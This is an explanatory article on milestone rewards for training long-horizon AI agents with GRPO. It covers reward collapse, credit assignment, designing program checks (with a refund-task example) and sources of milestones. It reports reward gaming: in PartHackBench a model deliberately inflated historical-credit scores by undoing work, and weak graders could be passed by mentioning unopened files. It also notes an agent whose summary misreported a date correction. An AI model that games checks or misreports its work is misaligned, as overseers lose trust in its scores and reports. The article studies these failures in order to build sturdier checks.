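# Milestone rewards for AI agents: rewarding intermediate states that a program can check

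## Why a reward at the end is often too little, and what milestones add

Milestone rewards are a method for training AI agents on long tasks. An AI agent is a language model that operates other software, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's records, taking one action after another until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Developers often train an agent by having it attempt a task many times. A program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score comes at the end and depends only on whether the whole task succeeded, so an attempt that got most of the way scores the same as one that got nowhere. Milestone rewards add credit for intermediate states that a program can confirm, such as a new database record with the right contents.

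The difference matters most when tasks are long, and the tasks that developers train on have been getting longer. The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the companies that build training environments for them, and found strong growth in office work, such as navigating the sales software Salesforce, filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets. Such jobs can take dozens of actions. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts tasks on graphical interfaces at 50 to 200 steps, typically with a single yes-or-no reward after the last one. For software repair, *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's attempts averaged 83.7 turns, where a turn is one message from the model and the software's response.

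### How an agent learns from a reward

Consider an agent that works in the admin system of an online shop. A lamp on order 1042 arrived broken. The agent's instruction is to refund the $40 that the lamp cost and to let the customer know. Four milestones mark progress:

1. The agent has opened the right order.
2. A return record exists for that order.
3. The refund is for the right amount, $40.
4. The customer has a notification of the refund.

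Success requires all four, and also that no other order has changed. This last condition rules out runs in which the agent refunds the right customer but also changes someone else's order. It is not a milestone, because it already holds before the agent does anything.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The *environment* is the software in which the agent acts, here the admin system and its database. Its *state* is everything true of it at a given moment, including records that no open page displays. The agent sees only part of the state, called its *observation*, such as a screenshot or the text of a page. It responds with an *action*, such as a click or a call to the refund function. A *trajectory*, or run, is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. In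 a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights so that runs with high reward become more probable.

An *outcome reward* is given once, at the end of the run. It is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it did not. When a program determines success from evidence in the environment, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the refund task, the program could read the database after the run and check that order 1042 and every other order contain what they should. Hu, Liu and colleagues warn that calling a reward "verifiable" does not guarantee that it is complete or that an agent cannot game it, although such rewards are easier to audit than human preference labels.

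A raw reward gives the training algorithm little to go on. A score of 1 carries almost no information on a task that the agent always completes, and a good deal on one that it almost never completes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) deals with this by comparing runs of the same task with each other. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, describe it as the method in most recent systems for training agents. One round goes as follows. The current policy attempts the same task G times from the same starting state, and a program scores the runs, which gives the rewards R_1 to R_G. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each run:

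A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of the tokens the agent produced in a run if the run did better than its group, which gives it a positive advantage, and lowers that probability if the advantage is negative. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy.

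Suppose the agent attempts the refund eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful run gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Explore More, Drift Less*: a lone success in a group of G runs gets √(G−1), and each failure gets −1/√(G−1). They consider this a weakness because one lucky run can dominate what the policy learns from the whole group.

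### When every run scores the same

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The rewards from these eight long runs in the admin system then give no information about how to change the policy. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) call this *reward collapse* in *Explorer-Zero*. It also happens when all eight runs succeed, but it does less harm in that case because the agent can already do the task.

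Some variants of GRPO compare individual steps across runs instead of whole runs, but they still get no reward signal from a group in which every run failed. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) proves this: if every final reward is zero, every return computed for a step is also zero, and so is its difference from the average. The policy may still change, though. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that GRPO often includes a penalty that pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference model. This penalty still applies when there is no reward signal, so a series of tasks that the model always fails can make it drift or even unlearn something.

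How often does this happen? Let p be the probability that a single run succeeds, and assume that the G runs are independent. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. With a reward that can only be 0 or 1, no other case leaves the rewards equal, so the probability of collapse is

p^G + (1−p)^G

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 2% of runs (p = 0.02) and each group has eight runs (G = 8). The chance that all eight succeed is negligible, and the chance that all eight fail is 0.98^8, or about 0.85, so about 85% of groups contribute nothing.

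Long tasks can easily have success rates as low as 2%. The first-visit paper uses a deliberately strict model in which a run succeeds only if all H of its actions are right. If each action is right with probability ε, the run succeeds with probability ε^H. An agent that chooses correctly 82% of the time would then complete a twenty-step task about 2% of the time. Real software is less strict, since an agent can often notice a mistake and go back. Even so, when Hu, Pramanick and colleagues tried an untrained 27-billion-parameter model once on each of their long computing tasks, it fully solved 3.2% of them.

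Collapse also occurs outside agent tasks. Agrawal and colleagues found that two small language models earned no reward on 42 to 46% of the mathematics problems in a standard collection and 79 to 83% of those in a harder one. A full pass of GRPO training over the problems lowered the highest share only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

Sampling more runs helps. Pu and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.05, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure rises from 34% with eight runs to 81% with 32. But harder tasks need more runs, with the number growing roughly as 1/p. The refund agent would need 149 runs per update on this one task to push the chance of collapse below 5%. At p = 0.01, it would need 299, according to Liu and colleagues.

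Other remedies change how the training algorithm handles failed groups, without changing the reward. Hou and colleagues list several: discard the uninformative groups and draw others, revise the failed answers, or bring in partial or complete solutions from outside, often from a stronger model. Discarding requires the fewest resources. It works tolerably when all-failed groups are rare, but at a success rate of 2% it throws away most of the batch, including the hardest tasks.

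### Partial credit for failed runs

Milestones address collapse by changing the reward. The eight failed refund attempts were probably not equally bad. One may have stopped at the login page, while another may have created the return record and then refunded $400. *Partial credit* is reward for the milestones that a failed run passed. In its simplest form, it is the fraction of milestones passed, so a failed run gets 0.25 for passing one of four and 0.5 for passing two. A successful run gets 1.

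Proposition 1 in *Explorer-Zero* gives the probability of collapse under this scheme. Consider only groups in which every run fails. Let q_j be the probability that a failed run passes exactly j of the K milestones. All G runs land on the same count j with probability q_j^G, and since any count will do for a collapse, the total is

q_0^G + q_1^G + … + q_K^G

With an outcome reward alone, collapse is certain once every run has failed, because all the runs get the same reward. With partial credit, it is no longer certain if failed runs can end at different milestone counts. Suppose that 40% of the refund agent's failures pass no milestone, 30% pass one, 20% pass two and 10% pass three. If all eight runs fail, the probability that they all pass the same number of milestones is 0.4^8 + 0.3^8 + 0.2^8 + 0.1^8, or about 0.07%.

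A typical all-failed group with these probabilities shows what the training algorithm gains:

| Milestones passed | Runs | Partial credit | Advantage, outcome reward only | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | +1.78 |

The update now favours the run that got as far as the correct refund, although it never notified the customer.

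Real agents seem to fail at different points in a task. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues tested agents on building a clean database from six months of messy retail records. They ran twelve versions of the task eight times each with two versions of a model, one before training and one after. All 192 runs scored zero on the final reward, so GRPO would have learned nothing from any of the 24 groups. A program that graded the agent's files after every turn found differences within every group. Some runs had barely begun, others had partly loaded every table, and at least one had built the complete database but used up its text allowance before submitting it. This is only one kind of task, and its designers chose it to illustrate their own method. But Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, saw something similar in simulated household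 chores, where 39 to 47% of runs during training reached at least one milestone and still earned nothing.

Liu and colleagues compared versions of Explorer-Zero, a system that generates its own practice tasks, with and without partial credit. By the end of training, about 22% of runs received zero reward with partial credit, compared with 39% without it. The two versions also practised on different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

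The proposition applies only to groups in which every run fails. Suppose that in the refund task, half the runs in a group succeed, while the other half pass all four milestones but also alter another customer's order. The outcome reward separates the two halves, but the simple fraction of milestones passed gives every run a 1, so the group collapses.

The benefit also depends on where runs fail. If 97% of failed runs stall before the first milestone, a group of eight failed runs will still receive identical rewards at least 78% of the time, and the three later milestones will make little difference.

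The way GRPO rescales rewards also creates a risk. If seven runs pass no milestones and one merely opens the right order, that run gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only run to complete the task. When no run in a group completes the task, the milestones are effectively the whole goal, so a badly chosen one can do real damage.

Pu and colleagues doubt that partial credit is necessary. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, using only outcome rewards and groups of 32 runs. In February 2026 the model reached the top of the benchmark's public leaderboard. They then retrained it, changing one setting at a time. Cutting the groups to eight runs lowered the score by 16.4 points. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of final tests passed lowered it by 1.8 points. They argue that partial credit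 had been compensating for too little sampling, and that it also introduces an error, because it can reward progress along a route that doesn't lead to a solution.

The result is a good reason to try larger groups first, but it is limited. Each variant had only one training run, the smaller groups also meant less data overall, and passing a share of the final tests differs from reaching milestones along the way. More important, the model already completed about 23% of the benchmark's standard test tasks before any training, and groups in which every run failed disappeared within about ten updates. The refund agent succeeds only 2% of the time, so all the runs in a group of 32 would still fail 52% of the time. When Pu and colleagues turned to software repair, where a run costs far more, they halved the group size to 16. The case for milestones is stronger when successes are rare and runs are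 expensive.

### Which action deserves the credit

Even when some runs in a group succeed and others fail, a reward at the end does not separate the useful actions within a run from the rest, because GRPO computes one advantage for each run and applies it to every token that the agent produced in it. Suppose that a run opens order 1042, creates the return record, refunds $40 and then sends the notification to the wrong customer, while another run in the group succeeds. The failed run gets a negative advantage, and the update makes all of its actions less likely, including the three correct ones. Similarly, if a successful run contains ten pointless clicks, the update reinforces them too. Working out which actions in a trajectory caused its result is the problem of *credit assignment*.

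Zhang (2026) argues in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that agents have made this old problem much harder. When developers first applied reinforcement learning to chatbots, a trajectory was one answer of about 500 tokens. An agent's trajectory may run to 100 turns or more and several hundred thousand tokens, with software responding between turns. If one wrong call at turn 3 makes the task fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

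Wang and colleagues measured the effect on their household tasks by counting how often the same action in the same situation received advantages with opposite signs in different runs. At its peak, the share exceeded 40%. Opposite signs don't necessarily indicate an error, because a correct action can precede a failure it didn't cause. Over enough runs, a correct action should appear more often in successes than in failures, so the updates should favor it on balance, but this can take many runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that, at the worst point, less than a fifth of the learning signal remained after opposing updates canceled out.

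Adding up milestones at the end of a run does not solve this. In the table above, the two runs that passed one milestone have an advantage of −0.12 because others in the group got further, so the update slightly discourages opening the right order, even though that action was correct. But a program can also check the milestones after every action, which shows when the return record was created. The training algorithm can then treat the actions before that point separately from the actions after it.

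Verifying a milestone differs from judging a step. A program verifies the milestone by checking the shop's database for a return record on order 1042. A person, a language model or a process reward model (a model trained to score intermediate steps) judges a step by rating whether the agent's latest action was a good one. These ratings can cover every action, including those between milestones, but any of them may be wrong. A program's check is conclusive, but only about the specific facts it was written to test.

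## Writing a check that a program can settle

A milestone check is a short program that reads evidence from the environment and returns pass or fail. These programs can be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found faults that could distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms. A faulty check makes a leaderboard score misleading, but it does more harm in training, because the algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever passes.

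### Checkpoints began as a way to measure agents

Researchers first scored intermediate states to compare agents, at a time when most models failed long tasks so consistently that success rates could hardly tell them apart. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, divided tasks into subgoals by hand. To put a clean egg in a microwave, for example, an agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. A program compares the environment's text with a pattern for each subgoal, and the score after step t is the highest fraction that any state has matched so far:

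r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) · Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

Here s_i is the state after step i, g_k is one of the K subgoals, and f is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems so that each had only one valid sequence of subgoals. That simplified the scoring, but in real software there are usually several ways to reach the same result.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) dealt with this by fixing the order of milestones only where it matters. In one scenario, a user wants to text a friend while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to turn the service on and look up the friend's number, in either order, before it calls the message-sending function. Finally, the message database must contain a text to that number with roughly the right wording. A program scores how closely each turn resembles each milestone, from 0 to 1. It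 then finds the pairing of milestones with turns that respects the required order and has the highest average score.

ToolSandbox also has forbidden events, which Lu and colleagues call minefields. A run that triggers one scores zero, whatever else it achieved. In one test, the agent needed the current time but had no tool for reading it. GPT-4 invented a time and passed it to a function that calculates time differences. That call was a forbidden event, so the run scored zero.

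*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses checkpoints to grade 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm. Each checkpoint carries points and has its own grading program, usually a short Python function that inspects files, internal websites or chat records. A run that passes every checkpoint scores 1, and any other run scores half the fraction of points it collected. A run with three of four points therefore scores 0.375, which leaves a large reward for finishing.

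### What a check has to get right

The evidence should come from *trusted state*, meaning records that the check can read and the agent can change only by legitimate actions. The shop's refund table qualifies if a row appears there only when someone issues a refund. The agent's closing message doesn't qualify, because the agent can write anything in it.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 106 tasks on real business software, describes a run in which the agent had to enter a bill dated 20 March. The agent noticed that the bill was dated 19 March, opened the edit form, and moved on without confirming that the correction had worked. In its final summary, 86 steps later, it reported the bill as "dated 2026-03-20", but the database still held 19 March, so the check failed. Because an agent's account can be wrong in this way, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*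 (2026) scores damage by comparing the database before and after the run, and never counts the agent's account as evidence.

A designer can test whether a check depends on the agent's closing message by replacing that message with nonsense and running the check again. The result should not change unless the task's purpose is to tell the user something. In that case the reply is part of the work, and the check has to evaluate it.

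The check should also give the same answer on replay. If a designer restores the starting state, repeats the recorded actions and gets a different verdict, something outside the run is affecting the result, such as today's date, a live website or an unfinished background job. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in ToolSandbox, where tools such as weather search depend on outside services. Shi and colleagues avoid much of the problem by running local copies of the software with fixed versions and data, and resetting them before every task. Consistency matters especially for GRPO, because if two identical runs in a group receive different scores, the algorithm treats the difference as information about which actions were better.

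Another common fault is checking that something exists without checking its contents. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, extended TheAgentCompany to financial work and found that some of the original graders gave credit if a file existed or a keyword appeared in the record of the run. An empty report could pass the first check, and an agent could pass the second by mentioning a folder it had never opened. Milsom's graders instead recalculate the expected figures. For a year-end tax report, the grader adds up the client's income, gains and dividends from the source files and checks that the report's totals match to within a millionth.

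Changes shown on a screen may not have been saved. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 small tasks with web controls such as date pickers and filter menus, and counts only the *committed* end state. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts, and the agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros. It passes only if the invoice table has both filters, the other two tables have none, and the agent has clicked the invoice table's own "Apply" button. An agent that chooses the right options but doesn't click "Apply" fails. Each task comes with a list of such negative cases, which are states close to the right one that must not count. The page's code also hides the target values from the agent.

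A check can be too strict as well as too lenient. Milsom found that exact text comparison rejected correct spreadsheets over differences in row order, capital letters in a heading or the character that separates columns. The fix was to convert both versions to a common format before comparing them, and to require exact wording only where the instructions specified it.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a less obvious case in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. WebArena originally inspected the resulting page, the agent's answer or the final web address, but for some tasks a revised version checks for a specific network request from the browser. An agent that makes the same change through the site's programming interface never sends that request, so the check would fail it even though the result is the same. Checks on the resulting state don't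 have this problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which averages 27.25 checkpoints per desktop task, compares the final state with all of them in no fixed order so that different solutions can pass.

A check should require a particular value only if the agent could have known it. If the refund check required the reason code "damaged in transit", but neither the instruction nor the shop's rules mentioned a reason code, it would fail agents that had done exactly what the instruction asked. Reviewers of SaaS-Bench confirmed that the names, dates and amounts in each check had a clear basis in the task description. Only 45% of the candidate tasks passed the full review, which also covered whether each task was realistic and possible.

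Finally, the agent should get credit only for what it caused. The easiest test is to run the check before the agent starts and confirm that it fails. If order 1042 already has a return record from an earlier complaint, a check for "any return record" will pass an agent that does nothing. Comparing the state before and after the run removes this error, but it doesn't show who made a change, and a colleague or an automatic rule might issue the refund during the run.

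In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) settle this with an event log that records which actor made each change. For every condition that holds at the end, a program finds the latest successful event that changed the relevant data and credits whoever carried it out. If a colleague deletes the agent's record and then restores it, the colleague gets the credit. Yang and colleagues present this as a reproducible rule and don't claim that it identifies the true cause. The rule can clearly credit the wrong actor. For example, a colleague who changes a refund from $40 to $45 and back again gets the credit for it.

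### Kinds of check and their usual errors

Shi and colleagues sort their checks by the evidence each one uses. A *State-Check* tests objective facts, such as a database row, a number within a permitted range, a file, or a message sent to the right person. A *Content-Check* applies rules to a document, for instance by searching for a required phrase or extracting particular fields. An *LLM-Judge* is a language model that assesses what rules can't assess reliably, such as the quality of a report or a chart.

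State checks are usually the most dependable. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of scoring 120 completed runs against the verdicts of human annotators. Programs that read the application's exact state matched the human verdicts on 113 runs, while a language model that examined the agent's actions and selected screenshots matched them on 95. The model had only part of the evidence, and a screenshot can look right when the underlying record is slightly wrong.

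Errors in a state check tend to come from the query the designer wrote. One SaaS-Bench task requires invoices for a company called Arcturus Digital. The agent created a personal customer record for the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and attached the invoices to it. The check for the customer was worth one point out of 33, but four later checks looked up invoices, payments and balances under the company's name and also failed, so a single mistake lost the agent ten points. This is reasonable if the score is only meant to show whether the task succeeded, because the invoices did belong to the wrong customer. It is less useful as partial credit, because it hides anything the agent got right in those invoices.

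Content checks work well when the answer is short and factual. *TimeWarp* (2026) put answers such as codes, numbers and lists into a standard form before comparing them, and its programs then agreed with a language-model judge 99.87% of the time. Both methods are automatic and could make the same mistake, but the result suggests that a model adds little for such questions. Longer documents are harder to check. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), agents search the web and then produce work in Google's office applications. An expert who had not written the scoring programs agreed with them on 82 of 100 judgements. Cohen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

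Some milestones leave no trace in the final state. Opening an order doesn't change any record that matters to the shop, so the check must use an *event log*. The log should come from the server and include the result of each request, because an attempt to open an order may return an error. Logs can also have gaps. Milsom's graders search the record of the run for signs that the agent read the source files. If those signs are missing but the final report is correct, some of the graders give credit anyway, on the grounds that the agent could hardly have written the report without reading the files.

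Researchers also apply the word "verifiable" to two weaker methods. One is text similarity, which the training method ADMIRE uses to match milestones. It produces a score, so someone has to choose a threshold for a match. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which uses ToolSandbox, counts a scenario as a success when the average similarity exceeds 0.55. A run that matches three of four milestones perfectly and misses the fourth completely scores 0.75, so it counts as a success. Similarity is also poor at detecting the differences that matter most in business records, such as the one between "Refunded $40" and "Refunded $400", which differ by one character.

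The other weak method is to have a language model answer yes or no. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), each subgoal is a written note, and a model decides whether the agent fulfilled it. The training method MiRA also uses a model to check subgoals. This avoids writing separate code for every set of tasks, but the model's answer is still a judgment, even when the question is narrow.

The quality of the opinion depends heavily on the set-up. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) had one model summarise the logs of agents attempting hacking exercises, and another decide from the summary which checkpoints the agent had reached. Across twelve combinations of models, agreement with human raters ranged from a kappa of −0.33, which is worse than chance, to 0.72, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.78. All four combinations that used one particular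 model for the summaries scored below zero, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the evidence before the judge saw it.

OSWorld 2.0 limits the risk in a sensible way. Model judgements make up 11.53% of its total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. Its designers accept a judge's instructions only after testing them on labelled examples, including wrong states that are easy to confuse with right ones.

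### The four checks for the refund

The refund task from the introduction needs one check on the event log and three on the database. In the pseudocode below, `start` is a copy of the database taken before the run, and `now` is a copy taken at the moment of scoring.

```
new(table)    = rows in now[table] whose id is not in start[table]
by_agent(row) = in the server's log, the agent made the latest
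                successful change to the row's contents
                (ignoring updates to its status)

opened_order():
    return any event e in log where
        e.type == "order_read"  and e.order_id == 1042
        and e.actor == "agent"  and e.result == "ok"

return_created():
    return any r in new("returns") where
        r.order_id == 1042      and r.item == "lamp"
        and r.status in {"submitted", "closed"}
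        and by_agent(r)

refund_correct():
    rows = all f in new("refunds") where
        f.order_id == 1042
        and f.status in {"pending", "paid"}
    return sum of f.amount_cents over rows == 4000
        and by_agent(f) for every f in rows

customer_notified():
    buyer = start.orders[1042].customer_id
    return any m in new("notices") where
        m.type == "refund"      and m.order_id == 1042
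        and m.customer_id == buyer
        and m.status == "sent"  and by_agent(m)
```

Each check has to reject at least one state that is nearly right:

| Check | Near miss | Why the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| `opened_order` | The agent sees order 1042 in a list of search results, then opens order 1024 | The log has no successful reading of order 1042 |
| `return_created` | The agent fills in the return form for the lamp but never submits it | The record's status is "draft" |
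| `refund_correct` | The agent refunds $40 twice | The new refunds add up to $80 |
| `customer_notified` | The agent sends the refund notice to another customer | The recipient is not the buyer on the order |

The refund check adds up all new refunds because a search for *any* refund of $40 would pass the agent that paid twice. The refund check also accepts two refunds of $20, which is odd but gives the customer the right amount. The notification check takes the buyer's identity from the copy made before the run. If it used the current record, an agent that had accidentally changed the customer on the order could notify the wrong person and pass.

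The notification check also accepts a notice about a refund for the wrong amount. An agent that refunds $400 and tells the customer about it still fails the run, but it loses one milestone instead of two. This avoids the kind of cascading failure that led to a ten-point loss in the Arcturus Digital case.

The function `by_agent` ignores status updates because the shop's payment system changes a refund from "pending" to "paid" by itself. Without this exception, the agent would lose credit as soon as the payment went through. But the exception also gives the agent credit when a colleague submits a return that the agent left as a draft.

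The pseudocode assumes the shop has a standard refund notice. If the agent could write an ordinary email instead, a program would have to decide whether "your money is on its way" counts as notification. The designer can avoid this by telling the agent to use the standard notice, or leave that one question to a language model and accept a less certain answer.

Success also requires that no other order has changed. To check this, a program lists every difference between the two copies of the database and removes those that the task permits. If any differences remain, the attempt fails.

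### When a milestone has to hold

An agent that opens order 1042 soon moves to another page, so the check should pass if the agent opened the order at any point in the run. If the check looked only at the page open at the end, most successful agents would fail it. The return record must still exist at the end, because the shop needs it afterwards and an agent that creates the record and then deletes it has not helped.

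This leads to two rules for giving credit. Let m_j(t) be 1 if milestone j holds after step t and 0 otherwise, and let T be the last step.

- *Historical credit* counts a milestone that held at any time: the maximum of m_j(t) over all t ≤ T.
- *Current-state credit* counts it only if it holds when the program scores the run: m_j(T).

An agent that creates the return record, deletes it by mistake and stops gets historical credit for the record but no current-state credit. AgentBoard's formula is a variant of historical credit that keeps the highest fraction of milestones that held *at the same time*. If the agent deletes the return record before issuing the refund, the record and the refund each held at some point but never together, so AgentBoard's formula counts only one of them, while scoring each milestone separately counts both.

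Historical credit has an advantage in training because a run that created the record correctly and later spoiled it still contains a useful example of how to create one. Explorer-Zero rewards such runs for this reason. Historical credit also handles milestones that disappear during normal work. In many shops, a return is "submitted" until the refund goes through and "closed" afterwards. Under current-state credit, a check that accepted only "submitted" would remove the milestone just as the agent succeeded, so the return check above accepts both statuses.

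Its weakness is that the agent loses no credit for undoing work. When a record has to last, a better solution is to write a condition that stays true as the agent makes legitimate progress, and to base credit on the current state.

Other conditions have a deadline or must hold throughout the run. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has separate checks for actions due at a particular stage, for limits that apply to the whole run, such as a budget, and for the final result. A final check alone could miss an overspend that the agent later reversed, or a reminder that it sent after the appointment. ToolSandbox also counts a forbidden event no matter what the agent does afterward, which is right for harm that can't be undone, such as sending one customer's details to another.

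When the program reads the data also matters. *ClawMark* (2026) checks the live services after each turn instead of a saved copy, which may be out of date. Even then, a refund might still be in a queue when the check runs, so the designer has to either wait for the queue to clear or accept "pending" as a pass. A state that appears and disappears between two readings will show up only in the event log.

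### How much historical credit can overpay

Yang and colleagues built PartHackBench to measure what happens when an agent undoes its own work. A suspicious run may score higher than an honest one because it really achieved more, so they compared pairs of runs with equal progress. A separate program, hidden from the scoring methods, admitted a pair only if both runs ended with the same conditions satisfied and the same ones credited to the agent. Any difference in score within a pair is therefore *inflation*, meaning extra credit for no extra progress.

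Suppose a task has three conditions. An honest run satisfies the first two and stops, ending at (1, 1, 0). A second run briefly reaches (1, 1, 1), then reverses the last change and also ends at (1, 1, 0). Current-state credit gives both runs 2/3, but historical credit gives the second run 1.

To produce the inflated runs, Yang and colleagues told a language model to find legal sequences of actions that would maximise the historical score. The model had three attempts at each of 18 held-out tasks and found a matching run for 15 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these runs scored an average of .252 higher than the honest runs they were paired with (95% confidence interval .154 to .351). The inflation exceeded .10 in ten tasks and was zero in the other five.

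In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues added a rollback, a step that undid some of the work, to each of 14 honest runs. A scoring method detects the rollback if it scores the extended run lower than the original. They also tried two language-model judges. One, based on DeepSeek, estimated how much of the task was complete. The other, based on Gemini, wrote its own checklist from the task instruction and then applied it.

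| Scoring method | Mean inflation, 15 matched pairs | Rollbacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Historical credit | .252 | 0 of 14 |
| Current-state credit | 0 | 14 of 14 |
| DeepSeek judge | .022 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini judge with its own checklist | .017 | 12 of 14 |

The perfect results for current-state credit hold by construction. The pairs have identical final conditions, and the current-state score depends only on those conditions, so it can't differ within a pair. A run qualified as a rollback only if fewer conditions held at the end, which is what the current-state score measures. Historical credit's 0 of 14 is also guaranteed by the definitions, because each rollback run contains the whole honest run, so its highest point cannot be lower.

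The experiment did show that legal runs with a higher temporary peak are easy to find in this environment, and how much they gain. It also measured how well the two judges resisted inflation. They resisted it well when they scored runs designed to exploit historical credit. When the attacking model targeted each judge directly, mean inflation rose to .069 for the DeepSeek judge and .048 for the Gemini judge, still far below the figure for historical credit.

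The setting is small and artificial, with 18 test tasks of three to five conditions each and no network, simultaneous users, permissions or random failures. The conditions in the current-state score match one to one with those in the hidden program that defines progress. A designer of real tasks has no such guarantee. If the refund check omits the amount, current-state credit will reward a $400 refund as reliably as one for the correct amount. Because the attacking model was instructed to inflate the score, the results don't show how often an agent in training would discover the trick on its own.

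Even so, the comparison is a strong argument against historical credit for anything that has to last. An outcome reward would not have been inflated in these pairs either, but only because it gave every partly completed run zero.

There is much less evidence on attribution. Adding the rule about who made the latest change did not alter the average inflation on the shared pairs or the number of detected rollbacks. But only four tasks were designed to test attribution, and the matching procedure had already removed any pair in which the agent deserved different credit. The attribution rule could make far more difference in a shop where staff and automatic rules work on the same orders as the agent.

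## Finding the milestones and testing the set

The milestones for the refund task were easy to choose because the task has four obvious parts. On an unfamiliar task, someone has to work out which intermediate states mark progress before anyone can write checks for them. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), who introduced MiRA in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the source and reliability of subgoals among the main challenges of training with them.

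### Five sources of milestones

The simplest way to get milestones is to have an expert in the software list them by hand, but this is slow. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time needed to build OSWorld, a handmade benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, at about 1,800 person-hours, or nearly five hours per task. That figure includes designing each task and its final check, and adding intermediate checks would take longer.

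Some environments already produce usable signals. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 command-line tasks, often scores a subtask by the simulator's own success flag or reward. BEACON, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on household chores, also relies on environment signals. Office software produces plenty of events, but many, such as a page loading, have little to do with progress.

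The other three sources are automatic. A language model can extract milestones from a run that succeeded, an agent can explore the software and record what it achieves, or a coding model can write the checks along with the task.

| Source | Cost | Tasks it covers | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Hours per task | Any task the expert understands | The list follows the expert's own route |
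| Environment signals | Almost none once the environment exists | Mostly games, simulators and software with detailed logs | The signal marks an event that isn't progress |
| Successful runs | A few calls to a language model per task | Only tasks that the agent has already completed | The list includes accidents of one run |
| An agent's exploration | Training a second agent | Only tasks that the exploring agent can complete | Trivial milestones, such as logging in |
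| Generated code | Cents to dollars per task | Software whose state a program can read | The code checks too little or misreads the task |

### ADMIRE: milestones from successful runs

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, developed ADMIRE to train agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots, tapping and typing. In each round of training, the agent attempts four tasks eight times each, with at most 20 actions per run, and a program determines which runs succeeded. ADMIRE then works as follows:

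1. When a task has its first success, the language model GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the actions in that run, along with the screenshots. It drops the redundant actions and writes a short ordered list of essential steps. Placeholders replace specific details, as in `Input <Name> as the note name`.
2. When a later run succeeds, GPT-4o compares it with the list. It keeps the list unless the new run shows a shorter or more precise route. If the agent has learned to use a search bar instead of scrolling, for example, the list changes to match.
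3. A smaller model, Sentence-BERT, converts the description of each action into a vector and does the same for the next milestone on the list. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeds 0.75, the milestone counts as reached and a pointer moves to the next one. ADMIRE never compares an action with any other milestone, so the agent can't skip ahead.
4. Each action receives a milestone bonus, which depends on whether the run succeeded.

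Let K be the number of milestones on the list and k_t the number reached by step t. Let s_t be the similarity score if the action at step t reached a milestone, and 0 otherwise. The bonus b_t is

- in a successful run: b_t = s_t
- in a failed run: b_t = k_t/K + 0.5 · s_t

The total reward for the action is the outcome (1 or 0) plus λ · b_t, minus a penalty of 0.5 if the action has an invalid format. The weight λ starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch (one round of training), so it falls to about 0.11 after 100 epochs.

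If a failed run reaches the first of four milestones at its second action, with a similarity of 0.9, that action gets a bonus of 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. Each action after it gets 0.25 until the run reaches another milestone. In a successful run, the same action would get 0.9 and the actions after it would get no bonus. The reasoning is that a successful run already has its outcome reward, so its bonus should go only to the few actions that mattered, while a failed run's bonus should also reflect how far the run got.

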